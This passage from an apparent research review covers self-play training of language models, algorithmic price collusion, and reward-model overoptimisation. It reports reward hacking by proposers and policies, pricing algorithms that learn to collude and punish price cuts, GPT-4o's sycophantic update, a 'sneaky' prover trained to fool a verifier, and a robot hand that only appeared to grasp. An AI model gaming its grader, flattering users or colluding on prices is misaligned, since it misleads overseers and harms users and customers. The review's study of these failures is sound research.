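| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
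| Off | Correctness | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Correctness | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |
| Untrained model | | | 14% | 53% |

The solver learned Python almost as well from agreement as from correct answers when the filter was on. Every Python run without the filter ended far below the untrained model. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter determines whether self-play is stable, and that a better reward can't make up for a missing filter.

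The Python results support this strongly, but those from the tiny language are more mixed. In Python, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting level without the filter. Pu and colleagues explain that unfiltered Python programs can print something different on each run, for instance because of random ordering, so even a reward based on the true output becomes uninformative. The tiny language is designed to rule out such programs. Its test had only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the gap between 58% without the filter and 60% with it is too small to show that the filter helped.

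When the solver learned from agreement on unfiltered Python programs, its answers became almost unanimous and almost always wrong within about 200 steps. A solver that answers "0" to everything would earn the full agreement reward even with the filter on, but the filter presumably makes this solution harder to reach, because the model's answers to a clear program already tend to cluster around the right one. The longest runs lasted 700 steps, and it is unknown whether the filter would keep working beyond that.

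Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". In the unfiltered Python runs where the solver learned from agreement between its own answers, training collapsed faster when the proposer was scored against true outputs. They suggest that this proposer concentrated on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's answers could most easily become unanimous.

This finding is tentative. It isn't obvious why clean programs should speed up collapse when the filter is off, since the solver learns well with the filter on, when it trains only on working programs with consistent outputs. In the tiny language, the run with access to true outputs also ended higher, at 38% instead of 18%. Pu and colleagues give one result per condition and don't report the spread across random seeds, so a difference in speed between two runs could be partly chance.

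They then let a fixed fraction of the faulty programs through the filter, while the solver learned from agreement and the proposer relied on its own claims. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its actual accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. The average score on a broader mix of tests did not show this collapse. It was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value. Comparing rewards with true answers during training gave a much earlier warning.

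In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of the faulty programs through. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter. That is strange, because the run that let 5% through from the start did almost as well as the strict one. Either faulty programs do more harm when they arrive later, or individual runs vary a lot.

Even with a strict filter, the solver didn't improve indefinitely. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly until about step 440 by training on stored problems, and then stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mainly because few matched the solver's level.

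### New wording for the same problem

A proposer can also write valid questions that teach the solver nothing new. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even though a decline in R-Zero's repetition penalty during training suggested that the questions were becoming more varied.

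R-Zero compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier batches without penalty. It also compares the questions' wording instead of the reasoning they require, so it can treat a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels even when the same method solves both.

Li and colleagues' method keeps a record of past questions and translates each into a short program that represents how to solve it. The proposer loses reward if a new question's program resembles earlier ones. The solver also keeps practising on some old questions. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6% on the mathematics benchmarks. R-Zero peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, almost back to where the model had started.

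*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured the same narrowing by topic. Mishra grouped problems from an existing mathematics dataset into 128 clusters and assigned each generated question to the nearest one. Questions from the untrained model fell into 89 clusters, but those from R-Zero's proposer fell into only 65. One cluster received 951 questions, almost all about whether one polynomial divides another.

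Mishra's system, Prism, gives the proposer extra reward for questions in neglected clusters, and its questions covered 107 clusters. This is partly because Prism's reward used the same clusters that Mishra used to measure coverage. The solver's accuracy on a 500-question benchmark rose only from 79.6% to 81.0%, or about seven questions, and two of the four reward strengths Mishra tried did worse than R-Zero.

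Dineen and colleagues found that most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, while common measures of repeated wording stayed flat. Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, temporarily bans a random 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments that the proposer can use, with a new selection for every batch. Like dropout inside a neural network, this keeps the proposer from relying on one fixed combination.

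The 25% ban raised the final average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.8% for a model with 8 billion parameters. For a model with 4 billion, the 25% ban lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while the 15% ban raised it from 38.3% to 39.3%. Dineen and colleagues think the smaller model has less capacity to work around missing words.

To test whether the questions themselves were better, the researchers trained fresh solvers on the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, keeping only those whose answers another model confirmed. The solver trained on questions written under vocabulary dropout scored 41.3%, against 38.2% for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero questions. But the other model confirmed only 20–31% of the answers in each set, so variety doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels.

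R-Zero also declines more severely in some studies than in others. In Dineen and colleagues' version, the 4-billion-parameter model still scored well above its untrained level of 30.1% after five rounds. They rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority vote, and they used different benchmarks and test settings. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

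### Two hundred rounds with a proof checker

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the longest run in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their solver writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. They gave it 3,323 problems, most translated from existing mathematics problems, and ran the training for 200 rounds.

For each problem that the solver hasn't yet solved, the proposer writes a related but easier one, and the solver attempts it eight times. The proposer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and a quality score. The difficulty score is the share of attempts that fail, but it is zero if they all fail or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A third copy of the model, the Guide, sets the quality score by judging whether the new problem is clear and relevant to the unsolved one. For example,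 a problem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts has a difficulty score of 0.75, and a quality score of 0.4 would reduce the proposer's reward to 0.3.

Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a shared mistake can't earn a reward. The proposer still degenerated when Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide. More than 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", and the statements became long and convoluted. These problems were hard enough to score well but didn't help the solver with its targets. Keeping the proposer fixed didn't work well either, because the solver soon learned all it could from the proposer's problems.

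The solver can also undermine the loop if its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, collapses. If its eight attempts are nearly identical, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the proposer's reward is zero in both cases. A standard training method caused such a collapse, so Bailey and colleagues trained the solver only on successful proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time. Entropy can also fall without self-play. When Dineen and colleagues trained a single model on ordinary school mathematics, its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10.

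Self-guided self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to solve more of the problems than Bailey and colleagues' best ordinary reinforcement learning was projected ever to solve, based on a curve fitted to the reinforcement learning results. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could solve with four attempts at each. However, the solver had trained on those problems and had about 1,600 attempts at each. The result is good evidence of sustained progress on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is better at mathematics in general.

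### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Parameters (billions) | Training length | Solver's reward depends on | Main influence on tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.6–4 | 4 rounds | Majority vote | Penalty for similar wording | Peaked after 1–3 rounds |
| Li and colleagues | 4 and 8 | 5 rounds | Majority vote | Record of past solution methods | Still improving |
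| Mishra | 4 | 4 rounds | Majority vote | Reward for neglected topics | Slightly better than R-Zero |
| Dineen and colleagues | 4 and 8 | 5 rounds | Proposer's answer | Random word bans | Better at 8, mixed at 4 |
| Pu and colleagues, filter on | 4 | Up to 700 steps | Agreement or true output | Running the program | Improved, then levelled off |
| Bailey and colleagues | 7 | 200 rounds | Lean | Target problems and Guide | Sustained improvement |

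Model size probably isn't the main reason some models keep improving while others decline. Larger models lasted longer before declining in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but in Li and colleagues' tests R-Zero also declined at 8 billion parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving for 200 rounds with Lean. Training length can't be compared directly because a round or step involves different amounts of work in each study, but short runs can hide a later decline. R-Zero looked successful after three rounds, so five rounds of improvement are limited evidence that models trained with Li and colleagues' method won't decline later.

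The type of verification is a more plausible explanation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks verification methods from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's assessment of itself, the weakest. It reports that stronger verification tends to go with stronger demonstrated improvement. However, this is a correlation across very different systems, and the Lean study also had a different starting model and training method, and a fixed set of targets.

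Verification can't be the whole explanation, because the proposer degenerated without the Guide even though Lean checked every proof. Li and colleagues extended improvement just by making the tasks more varied, without any better check on the answers. A loop seems to need both trustworthy answers and useful tasks, each maintained by something that the training doesn't change.

In Bailey and colleagues' system, much of this came from people. The target problems came from outside the loop, and the Guide stayed fixed during self-play. The researchers had also read problems generated in a long trial run and rewritten the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

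## Can independent learning algorithms come to coordinate without being told to?

In a self-play loop, one developer designs the rewards for both models. Rival firms, by contrast, each run their own pricing algorithm, which only has to raise that firm's profit. If these algorithms still arrive at prices above the competitive level, customers pay more even though nobody planned it.

Suppose two firms sell similar products and have no costs. Each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus the other's price. Cho and Williams (2024) assume this form of demand in *Collusive Outcomes without Collusion*. The table gives firm A's profit, then firm B's.

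| | B charges 4 | B charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 4 | 32, 32 | 40, 24 |
| A charges 6 | 24, 40 | 36, 36 |

If one firm charges 4, the other can't do better than charging 4 too, so 4 is the Nash equilibrium price, or competitive price. The firms would earn the most in total if both charged 6, the collusive price. But a firm that cuts its price from 6 to 4 while the other stays at 6 earns an extra 4.

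The price cut may be unprofitable if the firms compete repeatedly. If B responds by charging 4 for two rounds, A gains 4 once and then loses 4 twice. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts in this way.

### Sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms could learn to do this by trial and error. Their simulated sellers use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each round, the seller updates one of them:

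Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the value the seller puts on profit one round later. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. The two sellers can't communicate, and neither is programmed to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers achieved:

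Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the table above, a profit of 35 each would give a Δ of 75%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting studied most closely, Δ was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the sellers had failed to learn. To check this, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its own price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. This punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price, which is hard to explain as a simple return to the old prices.

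They also tested sellers for which punishment couldn't work. When sellers had no memory of past prices, profits were only slightly higher than the coarse list of prices would produce by itself. When sellers had a memory but gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), Δ fell to 16%. Together with the forced price cuts, these results are strong evidence that punishment kept prices high in these simulations.

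### Prices that rise together without punishment

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes another mechanism, which it calls spontaneous coupling. Its Q-learners have no memory of earlier rounds, so they cannot punish anyone. Each learner keeps one estimate per action and updates it only after taking that action.

The price table can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose each seller charges whichever price has the higher estimate in 95% of rounds and the other price in 5%. Each seller ignores future profits and has a learning rate of 0.05.

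1. Both sellers start at 6 and usually earn 36. Allowing for the other's occasional experiments, each seller's estimate for 6 settles at about 35.4. When a seller tries 4, it usually earns 40, so its estimate for 4 slowly rises.
2. One seller's estimate for 4 overtakes its estimate for 6, and it switches. The other seller now earns only 24 at 6, so its estimate for 6 falls and it soon switches too.
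3. With both at 4, each earns 32 and updates its estimate for 4 in almost every round. That estimate falls quickly. A single round is enough to take it from 35.5 to about 35.3.
4. The sellers now rarely charge 6, so their estimates for 6 stay almost unchanged and still mostly reflect rounds when both charged it. The higher price soon looks better again, and both return to it.

Each seller in effect compares the 36 it earns when both charge 6 with the 32 it earns when both charge 4. A correct comparison would hold the other seller's price fixed and would show that charging 4 always earns more. The sellers experiment independently, but they switch prices at nearly the same time, so their estimates contain the same error.

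Banchio and Mantegazza's method, applied to this table, gives a state in which both sellers prefer 6 about 93% of the time. Whether they reach it depends on their starting estimates. The calculation treats learning as continuous and assumes that both sellers start with the same estimates.

More experimentation can break the link. In Banchio and Mantegazza's own example, two players each choose whether to keep two dollars or put them into a pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally. Keeping the money always earns a player more. They proved, under the same two assumptions, that cooperation disappears if players choose at random in at least this share of rounds:

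1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The threshold is about 10% when g is 1.1 and 67% when g is 1.8. Coupling also disappears if an algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed, for example by calculating what the other price would have earned.

Coupling probably doesn't explain the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, since those almost vanished when the sellers had no memory. But Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can sustain high prices in another simulated market, one studied earlier by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Similar prices can therefore have different causes.

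### Recurrent high prices near a stable equilibrium

Cho and Williams show that sellers can reach collusive prices even when the competitive price is the only stable fixed point. Each firm in their model maximises only its current profit. It considers two descriptions of its rival's price, one in which that price is constant and one in which it is a linear function of the firm's own price. The firm keeps re-estimating both and shifts weight towards the one that fits better.

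If a firm expects its rival to charge a + b times the firm's own price, its best price with the demand in the table is

(12 + a) / (2(2 − b))

A firm charges 4 if it expects its rival to hold a constant price of 4 (a = 4, b = 0), but if it expects its rival to match every price change exactly (a = 0, b = 1), it charges 6, the collusive price.

Small random shocks move the two firms' prices independently. Occasionally they happen to push both prices up for a while, and each firm concludes that its rival's price responds to its own. Both then raise their prices on purpose, and each sees the other's increase as further evidence of a response. Cho and Williams show that this feedback can quickly raise prices to near the collusive level, where it stops. Independent shocks then pull the prices back down, with the firms undercutting each other on the way.

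These episodes become rarer as the firms learn in smaller steps, and they vanish as the number of firms grows. The eigenvalues at the fixed point describe only what happens after small disturbances, so they don't reveal these episodes. The episodes also don't occur if both firms always treat each other's price as constant.

In a record of prices, the pattern looks like a cartel followed by a price war, though neither firm is punishing the other. Such a record is therefore weak evidence of punishment. Forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, is a much better test.

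### Objections to the simulations

One objection is that learning takes too long. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years at five minutes per round. But the sellers started earning more well before then, and firms could train their algorithms in simulation before using them.

But training in advance has limited benefit, because sellers learn to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, similar to the cross-play losses in Hanabi. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level.

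Researchers also choose which algorithms to study, since firms rarely disclose the ones they use. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that existing studies typically pair identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, notes that simple markets let researchers use simple algorithms, which avoids many of the problems that arise when machine learning is used in practice.

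Calvano and colleagues added several complications to their market. Random changes in demand lowered Δ to 80% or 70%, depending on the size of the changes, and making one seller's costs a quarter of the other's lowered it to 71%. When a competitor entered and left at random, Δ fell below 60% and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. These results make it less likely that collusion depends on perfect symmetry or predictable demand. But the researchers added the complications one at a time, and a real market has many at once.

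### Petrol stations in Germany

Some of these objections do not apply to market data. German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, and machine-learning pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

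Nobody published a list of stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how they set prices. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the speed of responses to rivals. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the middle of 2017.

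Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software or train staff, and its decision to do so shouldn't depend on any one station's circumstances.

In the 2021 version, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, or 0.8 cents per litre, but stations with no competitor in their postcode area had no significant increase. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted but rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, if both did. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station without competitors should have benefited too.

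The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, which is consistent with the algorithms needing time to learn. The stations also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, summarise a later version that used four measures, including responses to oil prices and local weather, and classified only about 20% of stations as adopters. The average increase was larger, at about 15%, but the increase in areas with two or three stations that all adopted was still almost 40%. The published version also finds that margins in these small markets rise only if all stations adopt.

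The central result therefore held when the researchers substantially changed how they identified adopters, but they never observed adoption directly. A brand could have changed its pricing strategy in 2017 for reasons other than adoption, which might have produced breaks at many of its stations and raised their margins at the same time. Using the brand's adoption rate as a predictor would not remove this problem.

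It is also unclear whether the stations' algorithms were independent. Harrington (2024) writes that many stations in Germany adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same program, the supplier might have coordinated their prices through shared data or a shared rule. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand in the study. The data are good evidence that widespread adoption softened competition, but they don't establish that separate algorithms learned to collude.

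### Language-model sellers

Language models weaken the objection about training time, because they can adapt to a market through their context without changes to their weights. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested them in a market where sellers offer identical products and the one with the lower price gets all the customers. The competitive price there is close to cost.

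In the first experiment, seven standard learning algorithms set prices against one another for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. UCB favours options that it has tried less often, and two UCB sellers kept prices near the maximum. So most of these algorithms competed in this market rather than colluding. Sellers that saw only their own profits often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to get near the competitive price.

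The language models' behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers set them up. In one arrangement, the model chose a new price every round after reading the recent history, including its rival's prices. Two such sellers could keep prices high. In another, the model read a summary of its own profits every 25 rounds and assigned a probability to each possible price, and the program used these probabilities to draw prices. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. The arrangements differ in several ways, so this comparison can't show which difference matters most.

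Mixed pairs sometimes fell into a pattern that Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest". The seller that could see its rival's prices kept its own price high, while the other, which could not, learned to charge slightly less. The first seller occasionally cut its price to win some customers, then raised it. Prices stayed above cost even though they never settled and the two sellers behaved differently.

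Firms may have a reason to adopt language models as sellers even if they have no interest in coordinating, because the models earned more than standard algorithms that were still learning. However, Bichler and colleagues found that this advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could calculate what every price would have earned. The experiments still use a highly simplified market, so they address the objection about speed better than the one about realism.

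### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Dorner explains that courts take this to require an agreement, which they have called a "meeting of minds", and usually want evidence that firms communicated. Firms that keep prices high only because each expects the others to do the same don't break this law. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, gave the practical reason that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

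This approach works when people have to talk to each other to form a cartel. It works poorly for learning algorithms that adapt to each other, because they can reach high prices without exchanging messages, and their owners may not know why prices rose. Clark and Ershov note that adopting such software independently would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions.

They suggest that regulators could test algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. This test might detect the strategies Calvano and colleagues found, but it would miss spontaneous coupling, which involves no punishment. It could also miss collusion that depends on a particular partner, since a trained seller may at first behave competitively with a new partner. For language models, Bichler and colleagues add that examining the model and its prompt isn't enough, because the rest of the set-up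 also affects prices.

Algorithms make some remedies more practical. A court can't order a manager to forget what a competitor might do, but it could order a firm to change how its software learns. If coupling were the cause, requiring the software to update all its estimates at the same speed might be enough. Someone would first have to show that coupling was the cause, which would probably require access to the software.

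Recent legal changes in the United States mostly concern shared software and shared data. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Under the settlement, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current non-public data to produce those recommendations.

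Even sharing pricing software does not always make firms liable. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same software, because the licences themselves did not restrain competition between the hotels. Two firms whose separately built algorithms learned to keep prices high would be even harder to hold liable under these rules, since they would share neither a supplier nor any private data.

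## What happens when a model and the system that grades it change together?

A firm's accounts show how much profit its pricing algorithm makes, but there is no comparable record of quality for tasks like giving advice or writing short stories, so developers who train language models on them usually rely on a reward model.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model, which is the policy here, writes several answers to a prompt, and people say which of two they prefer. Developers then fit the reward model to thousands of these comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

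1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of one point therefore means people prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to produce higher-scoring answers.

As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared to train the reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers shifts. Training also makes these errors matter more than they would in a random sample of answers, because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

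### A grader that stays fixed

Measuring how much damage this does requires knowing how good the answers really are at many stages of training, and asking people every time would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models, which stayed frozen, and used the large one to measure the true reward.

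They tracked how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the policy is unchanged and grows as it favours answers that the original would rarely have written. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. When the researchers skipped the training and simply picked the highest-scoring of n answers, the curve was d(α − βd). In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and falls, while the small model's own score keeps climbing.

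With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the first curve peaks at a gain of 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Whatever the constants, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks under reinforcement learning, and at twice that distance with best-of-n selection. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

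They attribute the shape to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the scores, which slows the gain but can't reverse it. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. The second, which is needed to explain the decline after the peak, is the grader's error on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the comparisons people made, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

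Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't increase the true reward at any given distance from that starting point. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and warn that the pattern may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate their graders.

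Their formulas leave open how the safe distance depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a rough answer. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the true gain grows like

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The reasoning assumes that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √log M. Moving the policy past this point can't help, because the data contain no information about which of the remaining answers are good. By this rough estimate, the limit on improvement with a million comparisons is about 41% higher than with a thousand, and doubling the thousand-comparison limit would take a trillion.

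Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the results closely. Their theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know which answers are good. This assumption fits a frozen grader, but not one whose later comparisons come from an improved policy.

The problem also occurs without a separate grader, in methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

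A frozen grader does not correct any drift. As training continues, the policy's answers fit the grader's scoring more closely, and once answer quality has peaked, a closer fit is a sign that the answers are getting worse.

### Fresh labels from people

An obvious remedy is to have people compare the new answers and then refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit but did not test it. Suppose that k graders in turn each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, and that each is as accurate around the policy's current answers as the first was at the start. The true reward is then

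R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example above, the gain at a distance of 7.4 is zero with a single grader and 2.56 with two in succession. The formula implies that with k graders, the peak gain is k times higher and occurs k times further out. This is implausible, because it means a policy that has already been through ten rounds of improvement has as much left to gain as an untrained one. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds.

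Refitting corrects the drift that arises when the policy's answers move outside the reward model's training data. It doesn't remove noise, because each new reward model has some of its own, and it assumes that people judge later answers as well as they judged the first. It also doesn't correct mistakes that people make consistently. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If viewers can't see the difference, the policy produces what they prefer and their new comparisons fit the existing reward model. Refitting then returns the same reward model, which is performatively stable even though it is wrong.

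People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

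OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. According to the passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the change weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

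This can happen even when neither signal is broken. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest reply has the higher total, 1.20 to 1.15. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering reply does, 1.33 to 1.28. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward flattering replies for as long as it runs.

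OpenAI's offline evaluations before release missed the problem, but some testers found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Those tests measured much the same short-term approval that the new reward was based on, so they were unlikely to reveal that the approval was misleading.

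The episode is good evidence that user ratings can push a model towards flattery, though it relies on OpenAI's own diagnosis. It is weaker evidence of a runaway feedback loop, because the update was live for only a few days and OpenAI has not described a later model trained on ratings of the flattering one.

Whether such a loop would correct itself depends on how people rate flattery once they have experienced it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments on personal conflicts, participants who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than participants who did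 not. Yet they rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

A grader retrained on those participants' ratings would therefore learn to reward flattery more. OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if bad advice eventually makes users unhappy with the model. But someone who loses a friend after a chatbot told them they were right may well blame the friend, in which case their satisfaction with the model wouldn't reflect the harm.

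### Training the two against each other

Developers can train a model to find weaknesses in a grader instead of waiting for people to notice them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned two roles. It earned reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions as the "helpful" prover and wrong ones as the "sneaky" prover. The researchers alternated between training the verifier and the prover.

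Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. As training went on, people with little time to check each solution judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately, so the same process also produced more convincing wrong answers. Training for clarity also left the helpful prover less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers.

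This arrangement corrects the verifier's exploitable weaknesses, because each trick that fools it becomes training data. It resembles a generative adversarial network, with the verifier as the discriminator, and could presumably cycle in the same way if the verifier trained only on the latest tricks and forgot earlier ones. The answer key, which neither model can alter, prevents the pair from agreeing on a false standard. Without one, they could reinforce shared errors, as solvers graded by majority vote did in the self-play experiments. Even with an answer key, the verifier learns only about the kinds of mistake that the sneaky prover finds.

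Later work applied the idea to tasks with no answer key. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to find poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then adds them to the reward model's training data. It identifies these answers largely through disagreement between reward models. This method catches errors peculiar to one model but would miss an answer that all of them overrate.

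In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots instead of eliminating them. This is part of a hypothesis they present as unifying a large literature. The proposal fits the majority-vote results, but the prover-verifier experiment shows that this outcome isn't inevitable.

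### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, the proposer, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to be rewarding and describes at most one new habit to penalise.
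2. A smaller model, the judge, checks every new answer against the current list of penalties.
3. Each penalty that an answer triggers takes 0.5 off its score.
4. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled answer triggers it.

Suppose two answers to the same prompt score 1.4 and 1.1. Without penalties, training favours the first. If the first answer triggers one penalty, its score falls to 0.9 and training favours the second.

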